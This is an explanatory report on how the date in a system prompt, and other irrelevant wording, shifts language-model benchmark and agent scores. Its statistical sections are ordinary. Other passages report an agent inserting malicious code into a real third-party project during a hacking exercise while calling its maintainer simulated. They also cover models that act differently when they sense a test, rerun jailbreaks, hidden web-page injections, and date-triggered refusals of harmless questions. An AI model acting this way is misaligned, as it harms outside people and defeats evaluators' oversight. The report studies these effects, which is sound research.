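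Dividing the average ranges by six and by four standard deviations gives a rough band for the difference between two ordinary days:

| Test | Average range over 2024 | Typical difference between two dates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (three benchmarks) | 2.5 points | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| HumanEval | 4.8 points | 0.9 to 1.4 points |
| GSM8K (about 132 questions) | 7.75 points | 1.5 to 2.2 points |

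An evaluator who runs GSM8K on a Monday and again on a Thursday should expect a difference closer to 2 points than 8. The full range still matters for the worst case, such as when someone reruns a test on many days and reports the best result.

Ranges over different numbers of dates aren't comparable either. GPT-5.1's range on GPQA was 4 points, close to the open models' average of 3.8, but it was measured over only seven dates. The standard deviation of its daily scores was about 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for the open models, so GPT-5.1 was probably more sensitive to the date, unless something else changed during that week.

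### Churn between two plausible dates

A score can stay almost the same while many of the answers behind it change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in language models that were compressed to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing their parameters less precisely. Accuracy barely moved after compression, but some answers switched from correct to incorrect and a similar number switched the other way. Churn is the share of answers that switch in either direction.

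Compression changes the model itself, whereas Zahran and colleagues reported in November 2026 how much churn the date causes when the model stays the same. They tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on GSM8K, HumanEval, four subjects from MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as "use no commas". They used 96 test items for each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The models used greedy decoding, and the date appeared in the format of each model's own template.

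The team used nine plausible dates, all real dates from 2024 to 2026. One was a baseline in June or July 2026, and the other eight were chosen at random. They compared all 36 pairs of dates. Median churn over the 24 combinations was 6.6% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 7.8%), or about six items out of 96, and the highest churn for any combination was 23.7%. Accuracy changed much less, by a median of 2.3 points.

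Moving the date forward by a single day produced a median churn of 4.3%. The averages for each model show that the distance between two dates mattered little, except for the two Llama models:

| Model | Churn after one day | Churn between two plausible dates | Answers with changed text | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 4.2% | 8.0% | 68% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.6% | 6.3% | 68% | 12% |
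| SmolLM3 (3B) | 16.0% | 15.9% | 68% | 27% |
| Granite 3.3 (8B) | 6.1% | 5.9% | 69% | 11% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 38% | 5% |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 8.9% | 9.5% | 81% | 17% |

The two models with the most churn, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, write out long reasoning first and sometimes never reach a final answer, which counts as wrong. Under the baseline date, this happened on 28 of gpt-oss's 96 IFEval items and 28 of SmolLM3's 96 HumanEval items. Some of their churn therefore reflects whether the model finished rather than whether it solved the problem.

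The switches also occur in models that finish normally. One MMLU question asks whether x² − 12 meets Eisenstein's criterion, a test that uses a prime number to show that a polynomial has no simpler factors. Mistral Small correctly identified 3 as a prime that works when the date was 10 February 2025. When the date was 25 November 2025, it wrongly accepted 2 as well, applied a nonexistent rule that only one prime may work, and answered that the criterion fails.

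### How churn and score are related

Suppose a new date turns L correct answers into incorrect ones (losses) and G incorrect answers into correct ones (gains), out of n items. Then

churn: c = (L + G) / n

change in score: (G − L) / n.

If the new date is neither better nor worse overall, each switch is like a coin toss between a gain and a loss. In m tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √m. Here m is the number of switched items, cn, so G − L has a standard deviation of √(cn). Dividing by n gives the standard error of the change in score:

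standard error = √(c / n).

With c = 0.066 and n = 96, the standard error is 2.6 points. The average size of a normally distributed change, ignoring its sign, is 0.8 standard errors, so the typical change should be about 2.1 points. The observed median was 2.3. The formula also works when churn is much higher. SmolLM3's churn on HumanEval was 20.5%, which predicts a typical change of 3.7 points, and the observed change was 3.5. The stable scores are therefore consistent with switches that mostly go in random directions and cancel out.

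By the same formula, a given churn rate typically changes the score less on a larger benchmark. With 6.6% churn on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, about 87 answers would switch, but the score would typically change by only 0.6 points. For someone studying which questions a model gets wrong, the list of those questions would still depend on the date.

The formula can also be used to compare the two studies. A typical difference of 1.5 to 2.2 points on 132 questions corresponds to a churn of roughly 4.5% to 10%. The median churn that Zahran and colleagues measured directly falls between these values, so the large ranges in the first study are compatible with the modest score changes in the second.

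To find pairs of dates with unusually different results, Zahran and colleagues also screened all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 for each combination and added the six that most changed the model's output probabilities. Among the resulting 14 or 15 dates, the best and worst scores differed by a median of 6.2 points. By Wan and colleagues' calculation, the range of 15 random draws should be about three times the typical gap between two, or about 7 points here. Chance could therefore explain most of these larger differences.

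The main exception is gpt-oss on IFEval, which scored 49.0% under one plausible date and 72.9% under another, a difference of 23 items. At most 32 items switched between any two dates, so the most even split possible is 27 switches one way and 4 the other. The probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is about 1 in 30,000 for a single pair of dates, or 0.4% after a Bonferroni correction for the 105 possible pairs. If the correction also covers the other 23 combinations, the probability is about 9%. The low score came with the date 2 February 2024, under which 42 answers never finished, compared with 28 under the baseline. Switches may therefore fail to cancel out when a date triggers a particular kind of failure.

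### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether the switches are too uneven to be coin tosses. It uses only the items that changed:

z = (G − L) / √(G + L).

The statistic z is the change in score divided by √(c / n), so the test uses the same two counts as churn. If the date has no overall effect, z is above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time.

Comparing each item with itself can detect much smaller differences than treating the two runs as separate samples. For a model that scores 70% on 96 items, the standard error of the difference would be 6.6 points with separate samples and 2.6 points with paired items at a churn of 6.6%. Wang explains that questions vary in difficulty, so an unpaired comparison must allow for one sample having easier questions. When both runs use the same questions, that variation largely cancels.

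For example, with the date 2 February 2024, gpt-oss lost 22 items and gained 10 compared with the baseline, a drop of 12.5 points. Using a normal approximation, the test gives z = −12/√32 = −2.1 and a p-value of 0.034. The exact version counts the possible coin tosses directly and gives 0.050. A third version, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.035. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test gave false positives in only 2% of cases on average. They recommend the mid-p version, whose false positive rate never exceeded 5%.

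Zahran and colleagues used the exact test and found no plausible date that significantly lowered any model's score after correction for multiple comparisons. Even before correction, only two of the 192 comparisons with random dates had a p-value below 5%, and one of those was an improvement. But the test was unlikely to detect a small effect. At the median churn, about six items switch, and the exact p-value falls below 5% only if all six switch in the same direction.

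*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest effect a test can reliably detect. With 96 items and 6.6% churn, a date would have to change a model's long-run accuracy by about 7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The injected-date study is therefore weak evidence against a real loss of 2 or 3 points under some plausible dates.

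Greedy decoding reproduced every answer when the date stayed the same, so the date caused the observed switches and the changes in score. Kotawala points out that a gap on one fixed set of items needs no significance test, because it is a fact about those items. A test is needed to claim that one date would also be worse on other questions of the same kind.

### Changes that a score does not record

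The text of the answers changed far more often than their correctness. Between two plausible dates, 38% to 81% of a model's final answers differed, but only 2.7% to 15.9% changed in correctness (churn). On MMLU and GSM8K, where each answer reduces to one letter or number, that letter or number changed on about 1.4 times as many items as correctness did. The additional changes were from one wrong answer to another.

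To test whether the differences in text mattered, the team asked GPT-5.4 to judge pairs of answers to the same IFEval prompt, one from the baseline date and one from another plausible date. They didn't tell the judge which was which, showed it each pair in both orders, and counted a winner only if both verdicts agreed. Where the texts differed, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model tested. It picked no winner in the 12 control pairs with identical texts.

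These verdicts show that the answers often differ enough for a judge to prefer one. They don't show that the date makes answers worse, because any two attempts at a writing task will usually differ in quality. A more informative control would have the judge compare two answers sampled under the same date. If it picked a winner about as often, changing the date would have no more effect on the verdicts than sampling a second answer.

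Switches also stop cancelling out when a test contains only past successes. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help from a model) that had all worked on Llama 3.2 under one date. Under each of eight other plausible dates, 68% to 85% still worked. More than half failed under at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed under all of them. Because every jailbreak had worked under the original date, any switch had to be from success to failure, so the lower success rates did not mean the model had become safer.

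A set of harmless requests that sound dangerous showed no such drop, because nobody had chosen them for their results. The four models that don't write out long reasoning still answered 97% to 100% of the requests they had answered under the baseline date. The jailbreak result is a warning for developers who keep a list of tasks their agent has passed and rerun it after each update, because a new date can only lower the score on such a list.

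### What carries over to agents

The relation between churn and score also holds for agents, because it depends only on how many tasks switch and in which direction. On 50 tasks with one trial each, a churn of 6.6% would typically change the score by about 3 points.

In agent tests, however, many results switch even when the date stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that the success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two trials under the same date give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.8, that is 32%, so a few extra switches caused by the date would be hard to notice.

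McNemar's test still works when each task has one trial per date, because an agent unaffected by the date is as likely to change from failing a task to passing it as from passing to failing. But the test also counts changes that would happen between runs with the same date, so a real effect has to be larger to be detected.

The size of the date's effect on agents is unknown and could be larger or smaller than in single-turn tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies, so a small early change caused by the date could grow in the same way. But many graders, including the one for the airline tasks, largely ignore wording, so an agent could phrase every message differently and still pass.

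GSM8K's larger ranges are partly due to its smaller number of questions. If MMLU had also had 132 questions instead of 285, its average range would have been about 3.4 points, up from 2.3. Unlike MMLU, GSM8K also involved random sampling. The larger ranges are therefore weak evidence that longer answers are more sensitive. In the greedy tests by Zahran and colleagues, where models wrote out answers to both benchmarks, GSM8K was if anything more stable. The largest churn between any two plausible dates averaged 10% on GSM8K, 13% on MMLU and 22% on IFEval, where a single comma can make an answer wrong.

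It is also unclear how far the results apply to the stronger models that developers now use as agents. The largest model was not consistently the most stable. Mistral Small, the largest of six models in the churn study, had the least churn, but the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, the largest of nine in the other study, had the widest average range on multiple choice and the widest range on GSM8K.

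## Why an irrelevant detail can change the outcome

A date can change the result of a task that has nothing to do with dates in at least four ways. Each would leave a different pattern in the results, and more than one may be at work at once:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| The date tips close choices between words, and later text builds on them | Gains and losses in similar numbers, and no date that is good for every model |
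| The model responds to what the date means | Large, one-sided losses at dates that clash with the rest of the prompt |
| The model has learned seasonal habits from human writing | The same months stand out across models and tasks |
| The date makes the situation look like a test | Changes mostly in cautious or risky behaviour, at dates that look fictional |

### Close choices between words

Changing the date in the prompt slightly shifts the probability that a model gives to each token. The most probable token usually stays the same, but if the top two are almost equally probable, a small shift can reverse their order. A model with greedy decoding then writes a different token, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

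Zahran and colleagues measured the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, for the next token x:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence between two sets of token probabilities is zero if they are identical. If a model gives one token a probability of 52% and another 48%, and a new date swaps them, the divergence is 0.04 × ln(52/48), or about 0.003. Random dates from 2024 to 2026 caused average divergences of about 0.003 at most in the four non-Llama models, so a typical date can reverse only close choices.

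Long outputs contain many close choices. With gpt-oss and SmolLM3, the two models that reason at length, at least 81% of the outputs changed under every date, however small the divergence. One programming problem asked SmolLM3 to count collisions between two groups of cars. Under the baseline date, its reasoning described a "straight" road and its code passed. Under a date in the year 3304, the first sentence of its reasoning described the road as "infinitely long", and the model reached the output limit while still reasoning, so it returned no code.

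The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the batch size, which is the number of prompts that a computer processes together. This slightly alters how the computer rounds its arithmetic but leaves the text of the prompt the same. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 produced a median churn of 4.2%, compared with 4.3% for moving the date forward by one day. SmolLM3 had the most churn from both changes (about 16%) and Mistral Small had the least (just under 3%). The churn from a one-day change therefore seems to depend on how many close choices a model's answers contain rather than on anything special about dates.

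Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also suggest that developers may train a model with one fixed system prompt, which would leave it sensitive to any edit. In line with this, the smaller Llama 3.1's MMLU accuracy varied as much across six wordings of the system prompt as across the dates of 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the mean in both cases. But changing the batch size gave 0.61%, so accuracy can vary almost as much when the prompt stays the same.

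The team also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. They expected this to reduce the influence of the date, but Llama 3.1's MMLU scores varied more across the year with chain-of-thought than without it. The date affected the first tokens of the reasoning, and the model then followed different arguments to different answers. Putting five worked examples in the prompt helped only slightly, lowering the average best-to-worst range on multiple-choice questions from 2.52 to 2.27 points across nine models.

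The chain-of-thought result is better evidence of a cascade than the wide ranges on GSM8K, because the model and the questions stayed the same, but it covers only one model and one benchmark. If the team sampled these answers at random, as it did its other written answers, some of the extra variation comes from the sampling.

### Cascades in agents

An agent has more opportunities to change course than a model that answers a single question. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in the airline task, such as whether to fetch the reservation first or ask the customer for more details. If a new date has a 1% chance of changing each one, the chance that all 20 stay the same is 0.99^20, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one changes. After that, the agent receives different tool results and customer replies, so its later decisions are no longer comparable with those it made under the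 original date.

The risk is higher in longer tasks because they involve more decisions. The 60,000 coding runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* contained 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run. At the same 1% chance per decision, 31 decisions give a 27% chance that the run takes a different course. The 1% is an assumption, and no one seems to have measured the real figure for a date.

An agent that takes a different course often gets the same result. If it passes a task 80% of the time and the new course works like an independent attempt, the two results will differ 32% of the time. An 18% chance of a new course therefore changes about 6% of results, without changing the average score.

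The coding runs show that meaningless differences can grow into large ones over a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* compared temperature 0 with each model's usual temperature and found that run-to-run variation was never lower at temperature 0 and was sometimes higher. There are no random draws at temperature 0, so the variation had to come from elsewhere, such as rounding, batching or the agent's environment. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so the outcome varied between runs on 37% of the tasks.

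### No date is good for every model

If dates only tip close choices, a date that helps one model should not tend to help the others. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked this on their three multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of models, they counted how often a date put both scores above their yearly averages or both below. This happened on 51% of dates, and chance would give 50%. The figure was also 51% when they compared one model's scores on two benchmarks. Even models from the same family, which share a chat template, showed no common pattern. Evaluators therefore have no "good" date to choose.

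Individual models' scores were less random. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between accuracy and the day of the year had a median of 0.02 but ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. If the scores for the 366 dates were independent, the correlation would rarely exceed ±0.1 by chance. Neighbouring dates must therefore have related scores, probably because they share a month and affect some of the model's choices in the same way.

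The two Llama models behaved similarly. They were the only models in the churn study with clearly less churn after a one-day change. The month explained 41% to 63% of the variation in how far a date shifted their output, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is compatible with cascades as long as each model has its own good and bad months.

Task 32 in the agent experiment fits this explanation poorly. All five of its failures occurred with the original dates, whereas random tipping should have spread them over the 15 date settings.

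### Dates that make a model refuse

Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most damaging dates, again in single-turn tests. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had used to find text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The search covered every combination of a day from 1 to 31, a month and a year from 0000 to 9999. That is about 3.7 million strings, including impossible dates such as 31 February.

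The search looked for the date that most changed a model's output probabilities on 32 ordinary prompts, relative to the baseline date, with early tokens weighted most heavily. At each of 50 steps, it estimated every date's effect from the model's gradients, which describe how small changes in the input change the output. It then computed the exact effect of up to 512 promising dates and moved to the one with the largest effect.

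The team kept two dates for each combination of model and benchmark. One was the date, among those visited by the search, that most lowered accuracy on 32 further prompts. The other was the date that shifted the output most, which they chose without looking at accuracy. They then tested both on 96 new items. After correction for multiple comparisons, five losses were statistically significant:

| Model | Benchmark | Date | Loss | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
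|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 points | 36 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 points | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 20.8 points | 24 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 | IFEval | 1 July 1963 | 18.8 points | 23 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 18.8 points | 19 | 1 |

Choices tipped at random would not split 36 to 1. But a large shift in output did not generally make models less accurate. For the four other models, the dates that shifted output most lowered accuracy in five of 16 combinations and raised it in ten. The largest loss among these models was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval, mainly because more answers never finished.

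Refusals caused most of the Llama models' drop in performance. The team read all 41 Llama 3.2 answers on MMLU and IFEval that changed from correct to wrong under the dates that shifted its output most. In 25 of them (61%), the model refused to answer. Ten were ordinary wrong answers. In the other six, the model broke a formatting rule by adding an objection to the date. One of these prompts asked for an essay without commas, but the model's opening sentence, which argued that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date, contained commas.

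Under the 1941 date, the model lost MMLU points mostly because it refused questions it could still answer correctly. When the team read its choice from the probabilities of the option letters, which made refusal impossible, the loss fell from 18.8 points to 5.2.

Llama 3.2's internal activity also changed in a way that fits the refusals. The team had trained small classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The classifiers wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts under the 28 September 1963 date, compared with about 1% under the date used in training. These figures are averages over the deeper half of the model's layers, which the team chose after seeing the results.

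### Editing the knowledge cutoff

The templates of both Llama models state a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above the date. With a date in 1941, the prompt implies that the model's training data ends 82 years in the future. To see whether this contradiction caused the losses, the team edited the cutoff line for Llama 3.2 and repeated the test:

| Cutoff line | MMLU loss, dated 25 February 1941 | IFEval loss, dated 28 September 1963 |
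|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |
| Deleted | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss. But a cutoff in the year 3000 keeps the contradiction and still reduces the loss by 40% to 61%, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation. Each figure comes from only 96 items, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

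Llama 3.1's worst date supports the same explanation. The model also refused under this date, even though its year, 3846, comes after the stated cutoff. The exact day mattered too. When the team kept the day at 14 July and tried about 50 years between 0001 and 9999, no year lowered Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K or MMLU by more than 5.2 points. Its MMLU score was slightly higher with 14 July 3846 than with the baseline date.

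Llama 3.2 was more sensitive to the year itself. Its IFEval score fell by 5 to 21 points for years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. But its MMLU loss also varied by day within 1963, from 5.2 points for 14 July to 19.8 points for 1 July.

A date probably affects the outcome through both its meaning and its exact string. An odd date may make the model almost as likely to refuse as to answer, and the exact string then determines which it starts to do. Once the model has written "I can't", the rest of the refusal follows. Consistent with this, Llama 3.2's MMLU and IFEval answers diverged from the baseline answers within the first few tokens under the most disruptive dates.

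The other four templates also state a cutoff, but the search found no dates that made those models refuse benchmark questions in large numbers. However, Mistral Small's refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 12% to 24% under the 1941 date. A date may therefore cause refusals in other models too when a request is already close to one they would refuse.

These results matter little when the injected date comes from a working clock. Among the plausible dates tested, the largest drop for either Llama model was 6.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Even 1 January 1970, which a misconfigured computer may report, had no more effect than a random date.

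A simulated date in an agent benchmark can be much further from the present, but no one seems to have run such a search on agents. The agents in the 1924 runs may have mixed up some dates because the year was unusual.

### The "winter break" claim

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was telling them to do the work themselves. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

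Rob Lynch tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo and reported the results in a post that Willison (2023) quotes. He collected 477 answers to the same coding request with a system prompt that gave the month as May, and another 477 with one that gave it as December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test comparing the two averages gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

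DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, considered the t-test invalid because the lengths did not follow a normal distribution. It says he ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. Science Times (2023) quotes his update that he still could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240.

Non-normal data alone would not invalidate Lynch's result. A t-test requires the averages to be roughly normally distributed, and the average of 477 values usually is, even if the individual values are skewed. With two groups of equal size and similar skew, much of the remaining error cancels out. The p-value might be somewhat inaccurate, but it is so small that this would hardly matter.

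The failed replication is a more serious problem, because Arawjo would probably have detected a real effect of the size Lynch reported, at least if he collected 240 answers for each month. Lynch's p-value implies a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, so the standard error was about 41 characters and the standard deviation of a single answer was about 630. With 240 answers for each month, Arawjo had about a 96% chance of detecting such an effect at the 5% level. If the 240 were split between the two months, the chance was about 74%.

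Even a successful replication would not show that the model's answers vary with the season, because the experiment used only one coding request and two months. Any two system prompts may lead to slightly different average lengths, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference. Matei Zaharia, the chief technology officer of Databricks, told CIO Dive that December text in the training data might be less detailed, but that the effect was small enough to be chance. If Lynch's samples were independent, his p-value makes random variation between answers an unlikely cause. But this request may still have produced shorter answers with the December prompt for reasons unrelated to winter.

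A habit learned from human writing should appear in many models, because they train on similar text. The 2026 studies found no sign of this in accuracy, since its correlations with the time of year had no common direction. But they calculated accuracy from the probabilities of option letters, which doesn't measure whether a model writes less in December.

The output of Llama 3.2 depended strongly on the month. January dates shifted it five times as much as the median date, and December dates about twice as much. This apparently seasonal pattern could come from the baseline, because Zahran and colleagues measured every shift from July, the month furthest from January. It could also come from the knowledge cutoff in the template, which is next to December and January. For Mistral Small, the year mattered far more than the month.

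### Dates as a sign of being tested

A date might also affect an agent by making the situation look like a test. If a model's training data ends in 2024, the data's mentions of late 2025 are mostly in forecasts and fiction, so a prompt with that date may resemble an invented scenario. The model could then act more carefully, as if it were being evaluated, or more recklessly, as if its actions had no real consequences.

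Some models do treat the true date as fictional. *Gemini 3* *is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*

 is the title of an essay about this behaviour. In that essay, a newsletter writer describes asking Google's Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, and the summary of the model's reasoning stated that it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model also accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery over the date, until it gained access to the internet. These are anecdotes from ordinary chats, and neither user varied the date to see whether the behaviour changed.

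The closest evidence from an agent comes from a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later asked the model whether the maintainer was real and categorised the invalid reasons it gave for saying the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of cases, the model cited the 2026 date, even though that date was correct and Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026.

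The date was one of many reasons the model gave, and several others were much more common. For example, it cited how quickly the maintainer approved code changes in 45% of cases. Its answers also didn't reliably predict its actions. After Järviniemi and colleagues edited the agent's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person, the model usually answered that an attack would do real harm. But when it resumed the task in a simulated copy of the incident, it still attacked in every observed run with up to 16 such edits. The date may therefore have been a justification that didn't influence what the agent did.

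Other experiments support parts of the explanation without testing dates. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real-world prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

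*WARP* shows that a sign of being tested can change what an agent does. It studied web-browsing agents that encounter malicious instructions hidden in web pages. On one benchmark, explicitly telling the agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the attacks' success rate by 10.9 points. A neutral statement of the same length did not lower it, so the extra text alone was not responsible.

No published experiment appears to have varied the date and measured whether a model recognises an evaluation, so there is little evidence for this explanation. The agent experiment is weak evidence against a large effect on airline tasks. A customer-service conversation set in 1924 or 2124 is obviously fictional, yet the scores differed little among the 14 shifted years. But the agent may have recognised the benchmark in every year, in which case changing the date would have made no difference.

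## Wording, tool names and useless context in agent tests

Researchers studied the layout and wording of prompts before they studied dates. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of single-turn prompts, such as spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. The accuracy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 differed by up to 76 points between formats.

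Llama 2 came out in 2023, and findings from that time often no longer hold. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 34% had clearly weakened. The effects that vanished were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while those that persisted were mostly about preferences and judgement. Sensitivity to formatting doesn't clearly belong to either group, so the 76-point figure is a poor guide to current models until someone repeats the measurement.

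### Synonyms and sentence structure

More recent single-turn evidence comes from Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They had a language model rewrite test questions in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models at temperature 0 on both versions:

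| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (open questions on medical cases) | 1.25 out of 50 | 0.54 out of 50 |

Changing the date caused about as many gains as losses, but replacing words with synonyms caused mostly losses. On MMLU, 22 of the 23 models did significantly worse with synonyms. This suggests that the synonyms made the questions harder, rather than only changing answers where the models had nearly chosen another option.

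In one example, a question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "hierarchy of needs", the standard name of his theory. The rewritten version changes this to "ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. Although the rewriting model had instructions to preserve technical terms, it replaced the one that the question was testing.

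Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammar, but damaged terminology could explain much of the same gap. On SQuAD, where the rewriting left the answer text in the passage untouched, synonyms did little more harm than new sentence structures. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), which took its synonyms from a tool for matching medical terms, found that these swaps often had little effect on accuracy.

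The structural rewrites are a cleaner test because they keep the words. No model lost more than 2.4 points on MMLU, but the average loss of 1.6 points is too large to come from random switches. With 14,000 questions and a churn of 6.6%, random switches would typically change the score by about 0.2 points. The loss may occur because models saw the original questions in training, or because some of the new sentences are clumsy, such as one that ends, "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?"

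### Rephrased requests, failing tools and new date formats

An agent can ask a question or look something up when a request is unclear, so it might cope better with new wording. But its tools can also fail or return data in an unfamiliar format. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how reworded requests and these tool problems affect agents built with 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

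They used two agent benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. From τ-bench, they kept only the 26 airline tasks without known faults. Each agent ran every original task five times, and then faced three perturbations:

| Perturbation | What changed |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments |
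| Tool faults | Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error |
| New formats | Tools used different field names, date and time formats, and nesting of data |

For each perturbation, the researchers calculated a robustness ratio:

R = min(perturbed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1).

An agent that passes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the rephrased ones has a ratio of 0.9. For tool faults and new formats, most models had ratios close to 1 on τ-bench and high ratios on GAIA. The ratios for rephrasing varied widely. Most of the strongest models did almost as well on rephrased τ-bench tasks as on the originals, but several models did much worse on rephrased GAIA tasks.

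### What the cap at 1 hides

The formula caps the ratio at 1, so an agent that improves gets the same score as one that doesn't change. In the experiment with fifteen years, the agent did better with shifted dates, and the uncapped ratio would be 1.13. Capping it at 1 would make it look as if changing the year had no effect.

The cap also turns chance variation into an apparent weakness. If rephrasing has no effect on an agent, its uncapped ratio is as likely to land above 1 as below it. The cap removes the high results and keeps the low ones. When the ratio's standard error is s, the expected capped ratio is about

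1 − 0.4s.

Suppose the perturbed runs on τ-bench also number 130 (26 tasks, five runs each). If every trial has the same chance of success, the expected ratio is about 0.975 for an agent that passes 80% of trials and about 0.92 for one that passes 30%, even when the perturbations have no effect. On GAIA, which has more tasks, the corresponding figures are 0.99 and 0.97. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the bias smaller, but it still lowers the ratio more for weaker agents.

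Even an uncapped ratio would not show churn, because gains and losses cancel out. Reporting both accuracies and the number of switches in each direction would avoid these problems.

### Why rephrasing did more harm than faults

Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a reworded request. The details of the perturbations make this result less surprising.

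According to the published pseudocode, the harness resolves most faults before they reach the agent. It retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of all calls return a fault to the agent. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of receiving at least one fault. Most of these faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout, and the agent can call the tool again.

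The new formats kept the information intact. A departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and "flight_number" became "flightNumber". If an agent used a new name in a tool call, the harness translated it back. Each value was still labeled, so the agent rarely had to guess what it meant.

In τ-bench, this perturbation changed dates from a year-first format to an American or a compact one. The high ratios are therefore weak evidence that agents can read dates in several formats. They don't show whether a different date would affect an agent's performance, because the dates themselves stayed the same. The researchers also applied all the format changes together, so a small loss from the date format could have gone unnoticed.

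Rephrasing can change the content of a request. GPT-4o was told to keep all the original information when rephrasing, but the only filters the paper describes remove formatting debris and very short outputs. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rephrased version mentions France and Paris, which completes two steps of the task for the agent.

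Other versions omit details. In one airline task, a customer has three checked bags, but a rephrased request mentions only "a few bags" and then "three total", without saying that they are checked. The number of checked bags affects the price, so an agent could charge the wrong amount. This example comes from a stronger setting that is not part of the main results, but the same model wrote the paraphrases in both settings. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from changes to the task itself.

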